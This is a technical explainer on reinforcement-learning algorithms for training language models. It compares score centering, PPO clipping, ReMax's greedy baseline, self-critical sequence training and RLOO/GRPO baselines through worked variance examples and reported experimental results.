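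Score centering subtracts the average score from the score of the sampled token. In the example without ratios, the average score is 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.6 = −0.20, so the centered scores are 0.6 and −0.4, and the average update is 0.48. This matches the true gradient only by coincidence, because score centering removes drift but still computes the covariance under the old policy. If A's current probability were 0.7, score centering would still give 0.48, while the true gradient would be 0.42.

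The average score depends on the probabilities of all possible next tokens. Storing these probabilities for 1,024 responses of 32,000 tokens each would take about 20 terabytes with Qwen3's vocabulary. Marek and Ryabinin store only the 128 most probable tokens at each position and approximate the rest with the training program's probabilities. This added less than 1% to the training time.

They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base on mathematics problems with increasingly severe quantization of the generating model. At 8-bit floating-point precision, training stayed stable over 800 steps without correction. Under the most severe quantization, score centering reached 30% accuracy on the training problems, capping ratios at 2 reached 12%, and every other method ended below 5%. They chose extreme conditions because milder mismatch takes longer to cause visible damage.

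PPO's value model may also reduce drift. An exact model would remove it on average, because subtracting the expected reward after each partial response makes the average advantage at that point zero. Some drift would remain if the model were inaccurate.

### Whether clipping is necessary

Ahmadian and colleagues removed clipping from PPO for both the policy and the value model, and this did no harm. Clipping had been active less than 5% of the time on average with Pythia-6.9B and Llama-7B policies. When they also removed the probability ratio, with λ set to 1, the reward rose slightly. They concluded that RLHF is close to on-policy training and rarely makes the large updates that clipping is meant to prevent.

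The experiment shows that clipping is unnecessary when ratios stay close to 1. The text was fairly short, with dialogue responses from the PPO-trained Llama policy averaging about 17 tokens. The experiment provides little evidence about long responses or samples that are many updates old.

Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, tested harsher conditions. (This Li did not write the ReMax paper or *The Optimal Token Baseline*.) They trained Qwen3-0.6B for 40 steps on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. In one setting, an 8-bit copy of the current model generated the responses. In another, the generating model kept its initial parameters throughout. PPO made four updates per batch, while the uncorrected policy gradient made one. The untrained model solved 8.2% of the test problems, and the trained models solved these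 percentages:

| Method | 8-bit generation | Stale generation |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy training, for reference | 46.5 | 46.5 |
| Policy gradient with no correction | 26.4 | 0.2 |
| PPO without clipping | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PPO with clipping | 26.2 | 0.0 |
| Ratios capped at 2 | 43.2 | 20.9 |
| Score centering | 46.5 | 12.2 |
| Capped ratios and score centering | 46.0 | 32.0 |

With 8-bit generation, removing clipping was disastrous. Clipping prevented the damage from repeated updates but did not correct the mismatch that 8-bit generation introduced, since PPO did no better than the uncorrected policy gradient.

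Clipping did not help with stale generation because the ratio had the wrong denominator. These PPO runs divided each probability by the policy's probability just before the current batch, so the ratio left out all earlier changes to the policy. Li and colleagues also tested a method that clips relative to the parameters that generated the text, centers the scores, and updates the generating model when the effective sample size falls below one half. This method reached 31.7%.

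Marek and Ryabinin found that PPO still worked when the generating model was up to 64 steps old but collapsed under quantization. Li and colleagues attribute both results to the choice of denominator in the probability ratio. This explains the first result well, but it is less clear that it explains the second, because Marek and Ryabinin used the generating program's own probabilities in the denominator, so their ratios already included the software mismatch. Their own explanation is that PPO's clipping suits the ratios that policy updates produce, but not numerical errors.

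*Missing Old Logits in Asynchronous Agentic RL* (2026) recommends separate ratios for policy updates and software mismatch, because a single clipped ratio cannot distinguish the two effects. Computing the separate ratios requires the training program's probabilities under the old parameters, which asynchronous systems may no longer have.

Long training can work without PPO's clipping if something else controls stale samples. FlashREINFORCE uses unclipped token ratios, makes one update per batch, and discards a whole response if its tokens' probabilities have changed too much on average since generation. After 6,000 updates on responses about four updates old, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way had improved its average accuracy on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions from 21.7% to 33.7%.

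Without the rule for discarding responses, accuracy leveled off after about 4,000 updates and was 30.6% near the end. A shorter experiment would have missed most of this difference. When the same threshold was applied to individual tokens, training collapsed by update 1,237. A token removed from the loss is still in the text that later tokens follow, so removing it cannot correct the error that token ratios leave. Hu and colleagues also found that average accuracy was slightly higher with one update on each fresh batch (28.5%) than with four updates on parts of a larger batch (26.8%).

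These results narrow Ahmadian and colleagues' conclusion. PPO's particular clipping rule may be unnecessary, but long asynchronous training still benefits from limiting how far samples can depart from the current policy.

The fraction of tokens that PPO clips is also a poor guide to how much staleness matters. *Stale but Stable* (2026) observes that in asynchronous training, most tokens' probabilities stay close to those under the policy that generated them, and it narrows the clipping range only for the small minority whose probabilities do not. Early in one of Li and colleagues' stale runs, 1% of tokens accounted for 78% of the total change in log-probability. With the larger Qwen3-1.7B, the effective sample size fell below one half at step 11, the same step at which training with capped ratios began to diverge from on-policy training.

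## ReMax and the reward of the greedy response

ReMax is REINFORCE with the reward of the greedy response as its baseline. The greedy response is what the model generates when it takes the most probable token at every step. Li and colleagues presented the method at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024 as a simpler replacement for PPO-RLHF that uses fewer computing resources. It has no value model, and it needs no probability ratios or clipping because it makes a single update on each fresh batch. The name combines REINFORCE with argmax, the mathematical operation that picks the option with the highest value. *Emergence of Exploration in Policy gradient reinforcement learning via Retrying* (Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) uses the same name for a different objective, the expected best return over several tries.

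### The algorithm

For each batch of prompts, the six main lines of code do the following:

1. Sample a response y to each prompt x.
2. Generate the greedy response ŷ to the same prompt.
3. Score both with the reward model and subtract, which gives r(x, y) − r(x, ŷ).
4. Compute the log-probabilities of the tokens in y.
5. Compute the REINFORCE loss from these log-probabilities, with the difference in place of the reward.
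6. Update the policy to reduce the loss.

ReMax uses the greedy response only to compute a baseline reward and does not train the policy on it. The update makes a sampled response more probable if its reward is higher than this baseline and less probable if it is lower.

In the two-response example, with A at probability 0.4, the greedy response is B and the baseline is 1. Sampling A gives an estimate of (3 − 1) × 0.6 = 1.2. Sampling B gives zero, because B's reward equals the baseline. The average is 0.4 × 1.2 = 0.48, which equals the true gradient. With a learning rate of 0.1, sampling A raises its probability from 0.400 to 0.429, while sampling B, which happens 60% of the time, leaves the policy unchanged.

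In ReMax, a sample identical to the greedy response gives a gradient of zero, but a language model rarely produces such a sample when responses are long. If a program grades answers as right or wrong, though, every sample with the same grade as the greedy response also gives a gradient of zero.

Taking the most probable token at each step may not produce the most probable response. Suppose the first token is X with probability 0.6 and Y with probability 0.4, and that ten equally likely continuations follow X but only one follows Y. The greedy response starts with X and has a probability of 0.06, while the response starting with Y has a probability of 0.4. The greedy response can therefore be unusual, and its reward can be far from the average.

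### Greedy baselines in image captioning

The greedy baseline is older than ReMax. *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues, 2016) used it to train image-captioning models. The reward was CIDEr, a score for how closely a caption matches human-written ones. Li and colleagues do not cite this work.

Rennie and colleagues chose the greedy caption as the baseline because the finished system would also write its captions greedily. A sampled caption became more probable only if it earned a higher reward than the caption the system would have produced in use. This reason is weaker for chat models, which usually sample their responses. Li and colleagues, for instance, sampled at a temperature of 0.7 when they evaluated their models on general instructions.

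Over four training runs, the average CIDEr score was 110.4 with plain REINFORCE, 113.2 with a learned baseline and 113.8 with the greedy baseline, so most of the gain came from having a baseline at all. Rennie and colleagues also found that the gradient's variance was generally lower with the greedy baseline than with the learned one. During the first epoch, however, it was much higher, because most sampled captions scored well below the greedy caption, which made the greedy reward a poor estimate of the average reward.

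They also tried a baseline that changes from word to word. For each word, the model keeps the words sampled before it and completes the caption greedily, and the reward of that caption is the baseline. The estimate remains unbiased because the baseline does not depend on the word itself. VinePPO uses a similar idea but samples several continuations instead of generating one greedily. The word-level baseline brought no significant gain on captions. It also needs a new continuation for every word, so it would take a lot of compute for long responses.

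The method spread to other text generation tasks. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning For Sequence to Sequence Models* (2018) presents the loss as a general technique for models that generate sequences. *Neural Keyphrase Generation via Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Rewards* (2019) adapts the method to models that first list keyphrases that appear in a document, then list keyphrases that describe the document but don't appear in it. During the second stage, the baseline includes only the greedy response's reward for that stage, so it matches the reward still to come.

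Luo (2020), in *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training*, tested whether the baseline response has to be greedy. Using one separately sampled caption instead lowered CIDEr slightly, from 122.7 to 122.1. Luo explains that the reward of one random sample is a noisy estimate of the expected reward, while the greedy reward may be too high or too low but is more stable. Using the average reward of several other samples as the baseline gave better captions than the greedy baseline with all four model designs. *Towards Retrieval-Augmented Architectures for Image Captioning* (2024) also uses the mean reward of a group of captions instead of the greedy reward. At least some captioning researchers had therefore stopped using the greedy baseline by the time ReMax brought it to large language models.

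### The argument against a value model

Li and colleagues argue that the value model solves problems that RLHF does not have. In games and robotics, episodes can be slow and the environment can respond unpredictably, so a network that predicts future reward saves simulation time and makes better use of past data. They contrast this with text generation, where a response takes seconds rather than the hour of a StarCraft II game, the chosen token fully determines the next state, and the reward arrives only at the end. They conclude that a value model is unnecessary because complete responses can be used to estimate the expected reward without too much computation.

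The claim about speed refers to models with fewer than 7 billion parameters, which usually finished a response within 10 seconds. Long reasoning takes much more time, and generation can then take up most of each training step, as in *DORA*. Slow generation delays both methods, since both wait for complete responses, but it delays ReMax more because ReMax generates two responses where PPO generates one.

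Tools make the next state unpredictable. A web search can return different pages on different days, and a simulated customer can answer the same question in several ways. This randomness would make ReMax's baseline noisier, because the greedy response would not always earn the same reward. The gradient would stay unbiased as long as the sampled and greedy runs were independent. They might not be independent if they shared an environment, since the sampled run could delete a file that the greedy run needs.

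Even without tools, much of the noise remains, because the policy samples its tokens at random. Li and colleagues acknowledge this noise and blame it for the poor results of plain REINFORCE with large models. A value model reduces the noise from both later token choices and the environment, so a predictable environment removes only part of the reason to use one.

The argument from late rewards is even weaker. A single reward at the end does not show which tokens contributed to it, and VinePPO improved results on mathematics problems with this kind of reward by estimating the value of partial solutions. ReMax instead uses the same baseline for every token, even after a failed web search has made success unlikely.

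These objections matter less for short tasks. After 250 training steps on the arithmetic puzzle Countdown in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026), Qwen-2.5-3B reached a reward of 0.5665 with PPO and 0.5747 with GRPO, which has no value model. PPO's value model seems to have added little on this task.

The evidence from longer tasks is harder to interpret. In *AgentGym-RL* (2025), GRPO clearly outperformed REINFORCE++ on a crafting game, a navigation task and web search. Neither method uses a value model. A 3-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO scored higher than a 7-billion-parameter model trained with REINFORCE++. The paper attributes the gap to the noisy whole-episode returns that REINFORCE++ uses, and describes GRPO's baseline as learned. But GRPO also uses whole-episode returns, and its baseline is an average of sampled rewards. A more likely reason is that GRPO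 compares attempts at the same task, while REINFORCE++ standardizes rewards across the whole batch. ReMax might share this advantage because it also has a separate baseline for each task, but the experiment did not include ReMax or a method with a value model.

### Why the gradient stays unbiased

For a given prompt and given parameters, the greedy response and its reward are fixed, so subtracting that reward leaves the average gradient unchanged. This is true even if the greedy response is very bad, although a bad response can make a noisy baseline.

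Li and colleagues also prove that the gradient approaches zero at some points during training if the learning rate shrinks as 1/√k, where k is the number of updates so far. The proof covers a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every possible token after every possible text. A zero gradient does not guarantee that the policy is the best one.

The bound behind this result grows with the square of the response length and is too loose to predict how real training will go. With rewards of magnitude up to 14, 256 tokens per response, 96 responses per update and 10,000 updates, it limits the squared norm of the gradient to about 300,000. For such a policy, the squared norm could never exceed about 50,000.

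The experiments did not fully meet the conditions for an unbiased gradient. Li and colleagues generated training responses with top-p sampling at 0.9, which draws only from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, this method draws the first two with probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33 and never draws the third. Like other mismatches between the sampling and training probabilities, this one causes the baseline to affect the average update.

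When the greedy response scores above the average sample, the average advantage is negative. The resulting drift pushes the policy away from the tokens that top-p sampling favors. The size of this effect is unknown. The PPO runs used the same sampling settings, so both methods were subject to the mismatch.

### Two ways to add the KL penalty

ReMax can subtract the KL penalty from the reward in two ways. The full-step version weights each token by the reward difference minus the penalties from that token onwards. The one-step version subtracts only the token's own penalty.

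Take the earlier response with three tokens, a final reward of 2 and penalties of 0.10, 0.05 and −0.02, and suppose the greedy response has a reward of 1.5. The weights are:

| Version | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-step | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| One-step | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.52 |

Only the full-step version gives the gradient of the KL-penalized objective, because each token also affects later penalties. Li and colleagues point out that the full-step penalty is noisier because it sums the log-ratios of many tokens.

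The two versions can differ greatly in strength. If each of 200 tokens has a log-ratio of 0.01, the total applied to the first token is 2 in the full-step version and 0.01 in the one-step version. Both versions worked in the experiments, but the full-step version needed a β of 0.01 instead of 0.1 to perform comparably.

This may affect the comparison with PPO, which uses the full-step penalty. Li and colleagues set β to 0.1 for both PPO and ReMax in their main experiment. If the ReMax runs used the one-step penalty, as the later adjustment of β suggests, ReMax was less constrained to stay near the reference model.

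### When the greedy baseline lowers the variance

For problems with two possible responses, Li and colleagues prove that the greedy baseline lowers the variance of REINFORCE until the better response becomes too common. The running example gives these variances:

| Probability of A | Greedy reward | No baseline | Greedy baseline | Mean baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
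| 0.4 | 1 | 1.16 | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 0.78 | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.23 |

At a probability of 0.4, the greedy baseline removes about 70% of the variance. At 0.9, it more than doubles the variance. The change happens at 0.75, in agreement with the condition in the paper's appendix,

p < 1/2 + r₂ / (2(r₁ − r₂)),

where p is the probability of the better response, r₁ is its reward and r₂ is the reward of the worse one. The condition in the main text has r₁ in place of r₂ in the numerator. It would put the threshold at 1.25, so the greedy baseline would always help. This appears to be a misprint.

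The mean reward gives a lower variance than the greedy reward in every row and at any other probability in a two-response problem. But the mean is hard to estimate from a single response, while the greedy reward takes just one extra generation.

The proof assumes that all rewards are positive, but rewards in one batch of the Llama-2 experiment ranged from −14.25 to 7.25. If we lower both rewards in the example by 2, to 1 and −1, plain REINFORCE has a variance of only 0.01 at probability 0.4. The variance with the greedy baseline is still 0.35, because lowering both rewards equally doesn't change their difference. With these rewards, the greedy baseline raises the variance at every probability.

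Negative rewards are not a problem in themselves. If the two rewards are −9 and −11, the variance at probability 0.4 is 23 without a baseline and again 0.35 with the greedy one. For any policy, replacing a baseline of zero with a baseline b changes the variance by

b × (b − 2b*) × E[‖s‖²],

where b* is the baseline with the least variance and s is the score. The greedy baseline therefore helps when its reward lies between 0 and 2b*. This is likely when the rewards for a prompt are far from zero compared with the differences between them.

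Rewards from a trained reward model often fit this description because they vary widely from prompt to prompt. Li and colleagues note, for example, that a request for a short story and a question about the capital of New Zealand can have very different reward distributions. After a full epoch of training, rewards in the Llama-2 experiment still ranged from −8.125 to 7.56. A running average over all prompts would remove the part of the reward that all prompts share. The greedy baseline can also remove much of the difference between prompts, which is probably its main practical benefit.

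With answers graded 1 or 0, the benefit depends on whether the greedy answer is right. If it is wrong, the baseline is 0 and ReMax becomes plain REINFORCE for that prompt. The average squared advantage gives a rough idea of the noise for some possible problems:

| Chance of success | Greedy answer | No baseline | Greedy baseline | Mean baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Right | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
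| 80% | Wrong | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 30% | Right | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| 30% | Wrong | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.21 |

The greedy baseline works well on problems the policy usually solves, provided the greedy answer is correct, but it usually has no effect on hard problems.

Li and colleagues suggest that higher variance late in training could help by slowing convergence when the policy might otherwise overfit the reward model. But noise slows useful changes as well as harmful ones, and their results with Mistral-7B got worse with more training. A KL penalty or stopping earlier addresses overfitting more directly.

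### Memory and training time

The memory saving comes from training one model instead of two. According to Li and colleagues' calculation, a trainable model with 7 billion parameters needs

- 12.6 GB for its parameters,
- 12.6 GB for their gradients,
- 75.3 GB for the optimizer's running averages, and
- 45.6 GB for intermediate results that backpropagation uses, with eight sequences of 512 tokens.

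These add up to about 146 GB for each trainable model, although the paper gives 147. A frozen model needs only the 12.6 GB for its parameters. PPO uses two trainable models and two frozen ones, which take 317 GB in total. ReMax uses one trainable model and two frozen ones, which take 171 GB, or 46% less.

The calculation assumes that the value model is as large as the policy. InstructGPT's largest policy has 175 billion parameters and its value model has 6 billion, so dropping the value model would save only a few percent.

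ReMax saves training time on the value model but spends extra time on the greedy response. If t_gen is the time to generate a batch of responses and t_back is the time to update one model, an iteration takes roughly

- t_gen + 2 × t_back with PPO, and
- 2 × t_gen + t_back with ReMax.

ReMax is faster when generating a batch takes less time than updating a model. This was the case for Llama-2-7B, as these measurements on four GPUs with 80 GB each show:

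| Method | Optimizer data in ordinary memory? | Largest batch | Hours per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Yes | 112 | 2.9 |
| ReMax | Yes | 152 | 2.0 |
| ReMax | No | 96 | 1.8 |
| DPO | No | 96 | 1.4 |

PPO fit on the GPUs only with its optimizer states offloaded to CPU memory, which slows training. ReMax's headline speed-up of 1.6 times, from 2.9 hours to 1.8, includes the time saved by avoiding this step. With the same memory setup for both methods, the speed-up was about 1.45 times. DPO was faster than both because it does not generate responses during training.

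ReMax loses its time advantage if generation takes more than a third of a PPO iteration. The formulas imply that a ReMax iteration takes 25% longer than a PPO iteration when generation's share is 50%, and 70% longer when it is 80%. *DORA* reports generation shares in this range, so ReMax may well be slower than PPO on long reasoning tasks. The formulas somewhat overstate ReMax's iteration time if the hardware has spare capacity, since it can generate sampled and greedy responses in parallel. Developers can also sample several responses per prompt and compare all of them with one greedy response. Luo used five samples per image, so the greedy caption increased the number of captions by only a fifth.

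Another way to save time is to cut the greedy response short. The baseline still does not depend on the sampled response, so the gradient remains unbiased. Li and colleagues found that a limit of 128 tokens worked about as well as 256 and shortened an epoch from 1.8 to 1.4 hours. Performance dropped significantly with a limit of 64 tokens. This shortcut relies on a reward model that gives reasonable scores to unfinished text. It would not work for mathematics problems where the answer comes at the end, because most shortened responses would contain no answer and receive a reward of 0.

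### Results with Llama-2 and Mistral

Li and colleagues ran their main experiment on Llama-2-7B, an open model from 2023, with Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset. They used 20% of the data for supervised fine-tuning, 40% for the reward model and 40% for reinforcement learning. ReMax and PPO reached similar rewards. GPT-4 then compared the trained models' responses to 805 prompts from the AlpacaEval benchmark with those of the supervised model:

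| Training after supervised fine-tuning | Win rate over the supervised model (%) |
|---|---|
| DPO | 68.3 |
| PPO | 78.3 |
| ReMax | 81.4 |
| DPO, then ReMax | 84.7 |

ReMax's lead over PPO is 3.1 percentage points, or about 25 of the 805 prompts. If we treat the two win rates as independent, the standard error of their difference is about 2 points, so the lead could be due to chance. ReMax's lead over DPO is much larger.

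GPT-4 may have chosen some ReMax responses because they were longer, in which case part of ReMax's win rate would reflect length instead of quality. Li and colleagues observe that ReMax's responses tend to be rich in content. In one printed example, about soil for cactuses, the ReMax response is more than twice as long as the PPO response and repeats its advice about drainage and organic matter several times.

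Plain REINFORCE did much worse than ReMax. On OPT-1.3B, the gradient norm grew rapidly and training diverged. On Llama-2-7B, training did not diverge, but the reward stayed lower than with ReMax. Li and colleagues present this as evidence that the greedy baseline reduces variance.

The ReMax experiments measured the length of the gradient instead of its variance, because storing many gradients takes too much memory. The average squared length of a gradient estimate is its variance plus the squared length of the true gradient. A shorter gradient can therefore mean less noise, but it can also mean that the policy has less left to learn. A collapsing policy may also have long gradients for reasons other than noise. The experiments show that REINFORCE needed some kind of baseline, but they did not test a simple average-reward baseline, so they cannot show that the greedy baseline was better than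 one.

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, which developers had already fine-tuned to follow instructions, with a 13-billion-parameter reward model called UltraRM. They took prompts from three public collections. AlpacaEval this time measured how often GPT-4 preferred the responses to those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The starting model's win rate was 92.78%, and training changed it to these values:

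| Source of prompts | 10,000 prompts | 20,000 prompts | 40,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 94.29 | 93.41 | 93.11 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 94.40 | 93.91 | 92.86 |
| ShareGPT | 94.28 | 94.78 | 92.80 |

The best of nine runs scored 94.78%, a record at the time for open models of this size. That is only 2 points, or about 16 prompts, above the starting model. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversation questions scored out of 10, the same model improved from 7.516 to 7.739.

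With 40,000 prompts, most of the gain on AlpacaEval disappeared, which Li and colleagues attribute to over-optimization of the reward model. They used a single random seed, and they did not run PPO for comparison because it would have required more tuning and computing power than they had. The experiment therefore shows that ReMax can slightly improve a strong 7-billion-parameter model, but not that PPO would have done worse.

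### Independent tests and current use

Huang and colleagues included ReMax when they tested their weighted baseline on mathematics problems. This setting is far from the chat data for which Li and colleagues designed ReMax. PPO and ReMax achieved these results after at most 285 training steps:

| Measure | PPO | ReMax |
|---|---|---|
| AMC23 (%) | 52.5 | 45.0 |
| GSM8K (%) | 81.1 | 82.4 |
| MATH-500 (%) | 69.4 | 70.8 |
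| OlympiadBench (%) | 24.1 | 24.6 |
| Gradient variance relative to squared gradient length | 17,400 | 16,300 |

ReMax was slightly ahead on three of the four benchmarks, and PPO led on the fourth, AMC23, by three of 40 problems. The two methods thus performed about equally well, although ReMax doesn't use a value model. ReMax's relative variance was only 6% lower than PPO's, and using the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt as the baseline gave nearly the same figure, 16,700. Relative variance measures noise relative to the size of the gradient, so this comparison avoids the main weakness of the gradient-length measurements in the ReMax paper.

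Huang and colleagues also combined ReMax with a learning rate that falls when the gradient becomes noisier, which matched or improved accuracy and training reward compared with a fixed learning rate. The same rule helped the methods that average over several responses, so the improvement does not depend on the greedy baseline.

Researchers can still run ReMax with current tools. Huang and colleagues did so with verl, an open-source library for reinforcement learning with language models. ReMax was motivated by the resources needed to train a value network, and *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026) raises the same concern when it introduces GRPO. GRPO also avoids training a value network, and its policy can learn from every response it generates, whereas ReMax generates a greedy response only to obtain its reward.

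## Averages over other samples, and how the baselines compare

If ReMax sampled its second response from the policy instead of generating it greedily, the policy could be trained on both responses, with each one's reward serving as the baseline for the other. With more than two responses, the baseline for each is the average reward of the others. Ahmadian and colleagues tested this method on language models under the name RLOO, short for REINFORCE leave-one-out, and credit the estimator to a 2019 paper by Kool and colleagues.

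### The leave-one-out baseline and the group mean

RLOO samples G responses to a prompt. If rⱼ is the reward of response j, the baseline for response i is the average reward of the others:

bᵢ = (1/(G − 1)) × Σ rⱼ, summed over every j except i.

The gradient estimate is the average of (rᵢ − bᵢ) × ∇log π(yᵢ|x) over the G responses. The responses are independent samples, so bᵢ does not depend on yᵢ and the estimate is unbiased.

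GRPO's baseline, the group mean r̄, includes the response's own reward. The other rewards add up to G × r̄ − rᵢ, so

rᵢ − bᵢ = rᵢ − (G × r̄ − rᵢ)/(G − 1) = (G/(G − 1)) × (rᵢ − r̄).

Subtracting the group mean therefore gives the leave-one-out advantage multiplied by (G − 1)/G. Suppose four responses have rewards of 3, 1, 1 and 1. The leave-one-out advantages are 2 for the best response and about −0.67 for each of the others. Subtracting the group mean of 1.5 instead gives 1.5 and −0.5, which are three quarters as large.

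Han and Hu consider RLOO practically equivalent to Dr. GRPO because the factor is the same for every response. Dr. GRPO is a 2025 variant of GRPO that subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation or the response length. The two methods still differ if the KL penalty is a separate term in the loss, because the factor shrinks the reward term but not the penalty. With four responses, this makes the penalty a third stronger relative to the reward term.

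### What dividing by the standard deviation changes

GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the example, the standard deviation is 0.87, so the advantages become 1.73 and −0.58. Rewards of 1.02, 1, 1 and 1 would give the same advantages. A prompt whose responses get nearly equal rewards therefore has as much influence as one whose rewards differ greatly, even if the small differences come only from reward model errors. With two responses, the advantages are always 1 and −1 unless the rewards are equal.

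If a program grades answers as right or wrong and the policy solves a problem with probability p, the standard deviation of the rewards in a large group is close to √(p(1 − p)). *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* shows that GRPO in effect multiplies each problem's gradient by 1/√(p(1 − p)). This weight is 2 for a problem the policy solves half the time, 3.3 at a 10% success rate, and 10 at 1% or 99%.

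The weight is the derivative of 2 arcsin(√p), so GRPO maximizes the average of that function rather than the average success rate. Raising a problem's success rate from 0 to 10%, or from 90% to 100%, counts about 3.2 times as much as raising it from 45% to 55%. The extra weight on easy problems is harder to justify than the extra weight on hard ones.

MaxRL, the method in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, divides by the group's mean reward instead. With many responses, this gives a weight of about 1/p, which is large for hard problems and close to 1 for easy ones. In one experiment, small models learned to navigate mazes, trained on 4 to 128 responses per maze. RLOO with 128 responses did worse than MaxRL with 4, and GRPO with 128 did worse than MaxRL with 16. More responses make RLOO's baseline more accurate, but in this task that did not make up for how RLOO weights problems.

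### When all rewards in a group are equal

If every response in a group has the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. With right-or-wrong grading, this happens with probability

p^G + (1 − p)^G.

With eight responses, the probability that all rewards are identical is under 1% for a problem the policy solves half the time, but 66% for one it solves 5% of the time. At a 1% success rate, even groups of 16 have identical rewards 85% of the time. Identical rewards may become more common during training, because GRPO and RLOO pushed success rates on individual problems towards 0 and 1 in the MaxRL experiments.

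These groups waste computation, but they do not bias RLOO, because its average gradient already accounts for them. The true gradient for a problem the policy never solves is zero. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards such groups and samples more prompts until the batch is full. This requires extra generation, and with leave-one-out advantages it would only scale up the average gradient, because the discarded groups contribute zero.

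When every response in a group gets the same reward, a baseline from outside the group avoids zero advantages but still does not distinguish better attempts from worse ones. If all eight responses fail and the baseline is 0.5, each has an advantage of −0.5, and the update makes all eight less probable. If the policy always fails on that problem, such updates average to zero and only add noise.

### ReMax compared with two-sample RLOO

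ReMax and RLOO with G = 2 both generate two responses per prompt. In the running example, where A has a reward of 3 and B a reward of 1, RLOO's gradient estimate is 1 if it samples one of each and 0 if it samples the same response twice. When A has probability 0.4, RLOO samples one of each 48% of the time. Its average estimate is therefore 0.48, which is the true gradient. Its variance is 0.48 × 0.52 ≈ 0.25, compared with 0.35 for ReMax. When A has probability 0.9, the variances are 0.15 for RLOO and 0.29 for ReMax.

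RLOO is never worse in this example. Let M be the probability of the more likely response and m the probability of the other, so m + M = 1. RLOO samples one of each with probability 2mM, which gives it a variance of

2mM × (1 − 2mM) = 2mM × (m² + M²).

ReMax uses the more likely response as its baseline, so its estimate is zero unless it samples the less likely one. That happens with probability m and gives an estimate of 2M. The variance is

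m × (2M)² − (2mM)² = 4mM³.

Subtracting RLOO's variance from ReMax's leaves

4mM³ − 2mM × (m² + M²) = 2mM × (M² − m²) = 2mM × (M − m).

This is positive unless the two probabilities are equal, so the methods have equal variance only when both probabilities are 0.5. Changing the two rewards multiplies both variances by the same number, so it does not affect the comparison.

However, ReMax backpropagates through only one response per prompt, while RLOO backpropagates through both, so ReMax can process more prompts in the same time. At a probability of 0.4, ReMax has lower variance for the same computing time if backpropagating through a response takes more than 1.25 times as long as generating one. At 0.9, backpropagation would have to take about 80 times as long as generation.

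The proof also does not extend to problems with more responses. Suppose three responses have rewards of 3, 2 and 1 and probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and each has its own logit. The greedy response has a reward of 2, so ReMax's baseline is exactly the average reward, while RLOO's baseline is the reward of one random response. The variance, summed over the three logits, is 0.26 for ReMax and 0.42 for RLOO.

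For long responses, we can approximate the comparison by assuming that the length of the score is unrelated to the reward and that the true gradient is small relative to the noise. If σ² is the variance of the rewards for a prompt, the noise is then proportional to

- σ² + (greedy reward − mean reward)² for ReMax, and
- σ² for two-sample RLOO.

Using a single random reward as the baseline doubles RLOO's average squared advantage from σ² to 2σ², but averaging over two responses halves the gradient's variance. RLOO and ReMax are therefore equally noisy when the greedy reward equals the mean reward, and RLOO is less noisy otherwise. ReMax could still have lower variance if responses with large score vectors tend to have unusual rewards and the greedy reward is close to the minimum-variance baseline.

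### Baselines with one response per prompt

Some methods avoid both a value model and repeated sampling by taking the baseline from responses to other prompts. *REINFORCE++* (2025) subtracts the mean of the whole batch and divides by the batch's standard deviation. In a large batch, such as 1,024 responses, both are nearly constant, so including each response in its own baseline adds negligible bias. Dividing every advantage by the same number also avoids GRPO's reweighting of prompts.

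A batch mean ignores the difficulty of individual prompts. If the policy solves half of the problems 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, the batch mean is 0.5, which is far from the expected reward on any problem.

A running average of past rewards for each prompt would account for the prompt's difficulty without extra samples. The FlashREINFORCE paper cites SPO (Xu and Ding, 2025) as a method that keeps statistics for each prompt. Past rewards do not depend on the current response, so this baseline satisfies the independence condition. It can be out of date, but a moderate error does little harm. If the stored average is 0.3 and the policy now succeeds 60% of the time, the average squared advantage is 0.33, compared with 0.24 for an exact baseline and 0.48 when the baseline is the reward of one other response.

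Stored averages only help on prompts that the policy has already attempted, whereas a value model can generalize to new prompts. Choi and colleagues object that collecting the averages for every prompt, and again for every new model, takes too much compute when the set of prompts is large.

The table compares the noise of these baselines for the same total number of generated responses, using the assumptions from the previous section about long responses. It covers two sets of graded problems. In the mixed set, half the problems have a 90% success rate and a correct greedy answer, and the other half have a 10% success rate and a wrong one.

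| Baseline | Responses generated per prompt | Responses trained on | All problems at 50% | Mixed set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact expected reward | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Batch mean | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Leave-one-out, G = 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Leave-one-out, G = 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Leave-one-out, G = 8 | 8 | 8 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| Greedy reward | 2 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

The batch mean is the ideal baseline when all problems are equally difficult, but the worst choice when difficulty varies widely. The greedy reward looks poor in the first set partly because ReMax trains on only half of the responses it generates. Increasing G brings leave-one-out closer to the exact baseline, but most of the gain comes at small values of G. Going from 8 to 16 responses would reduce the noise by only about 7%.

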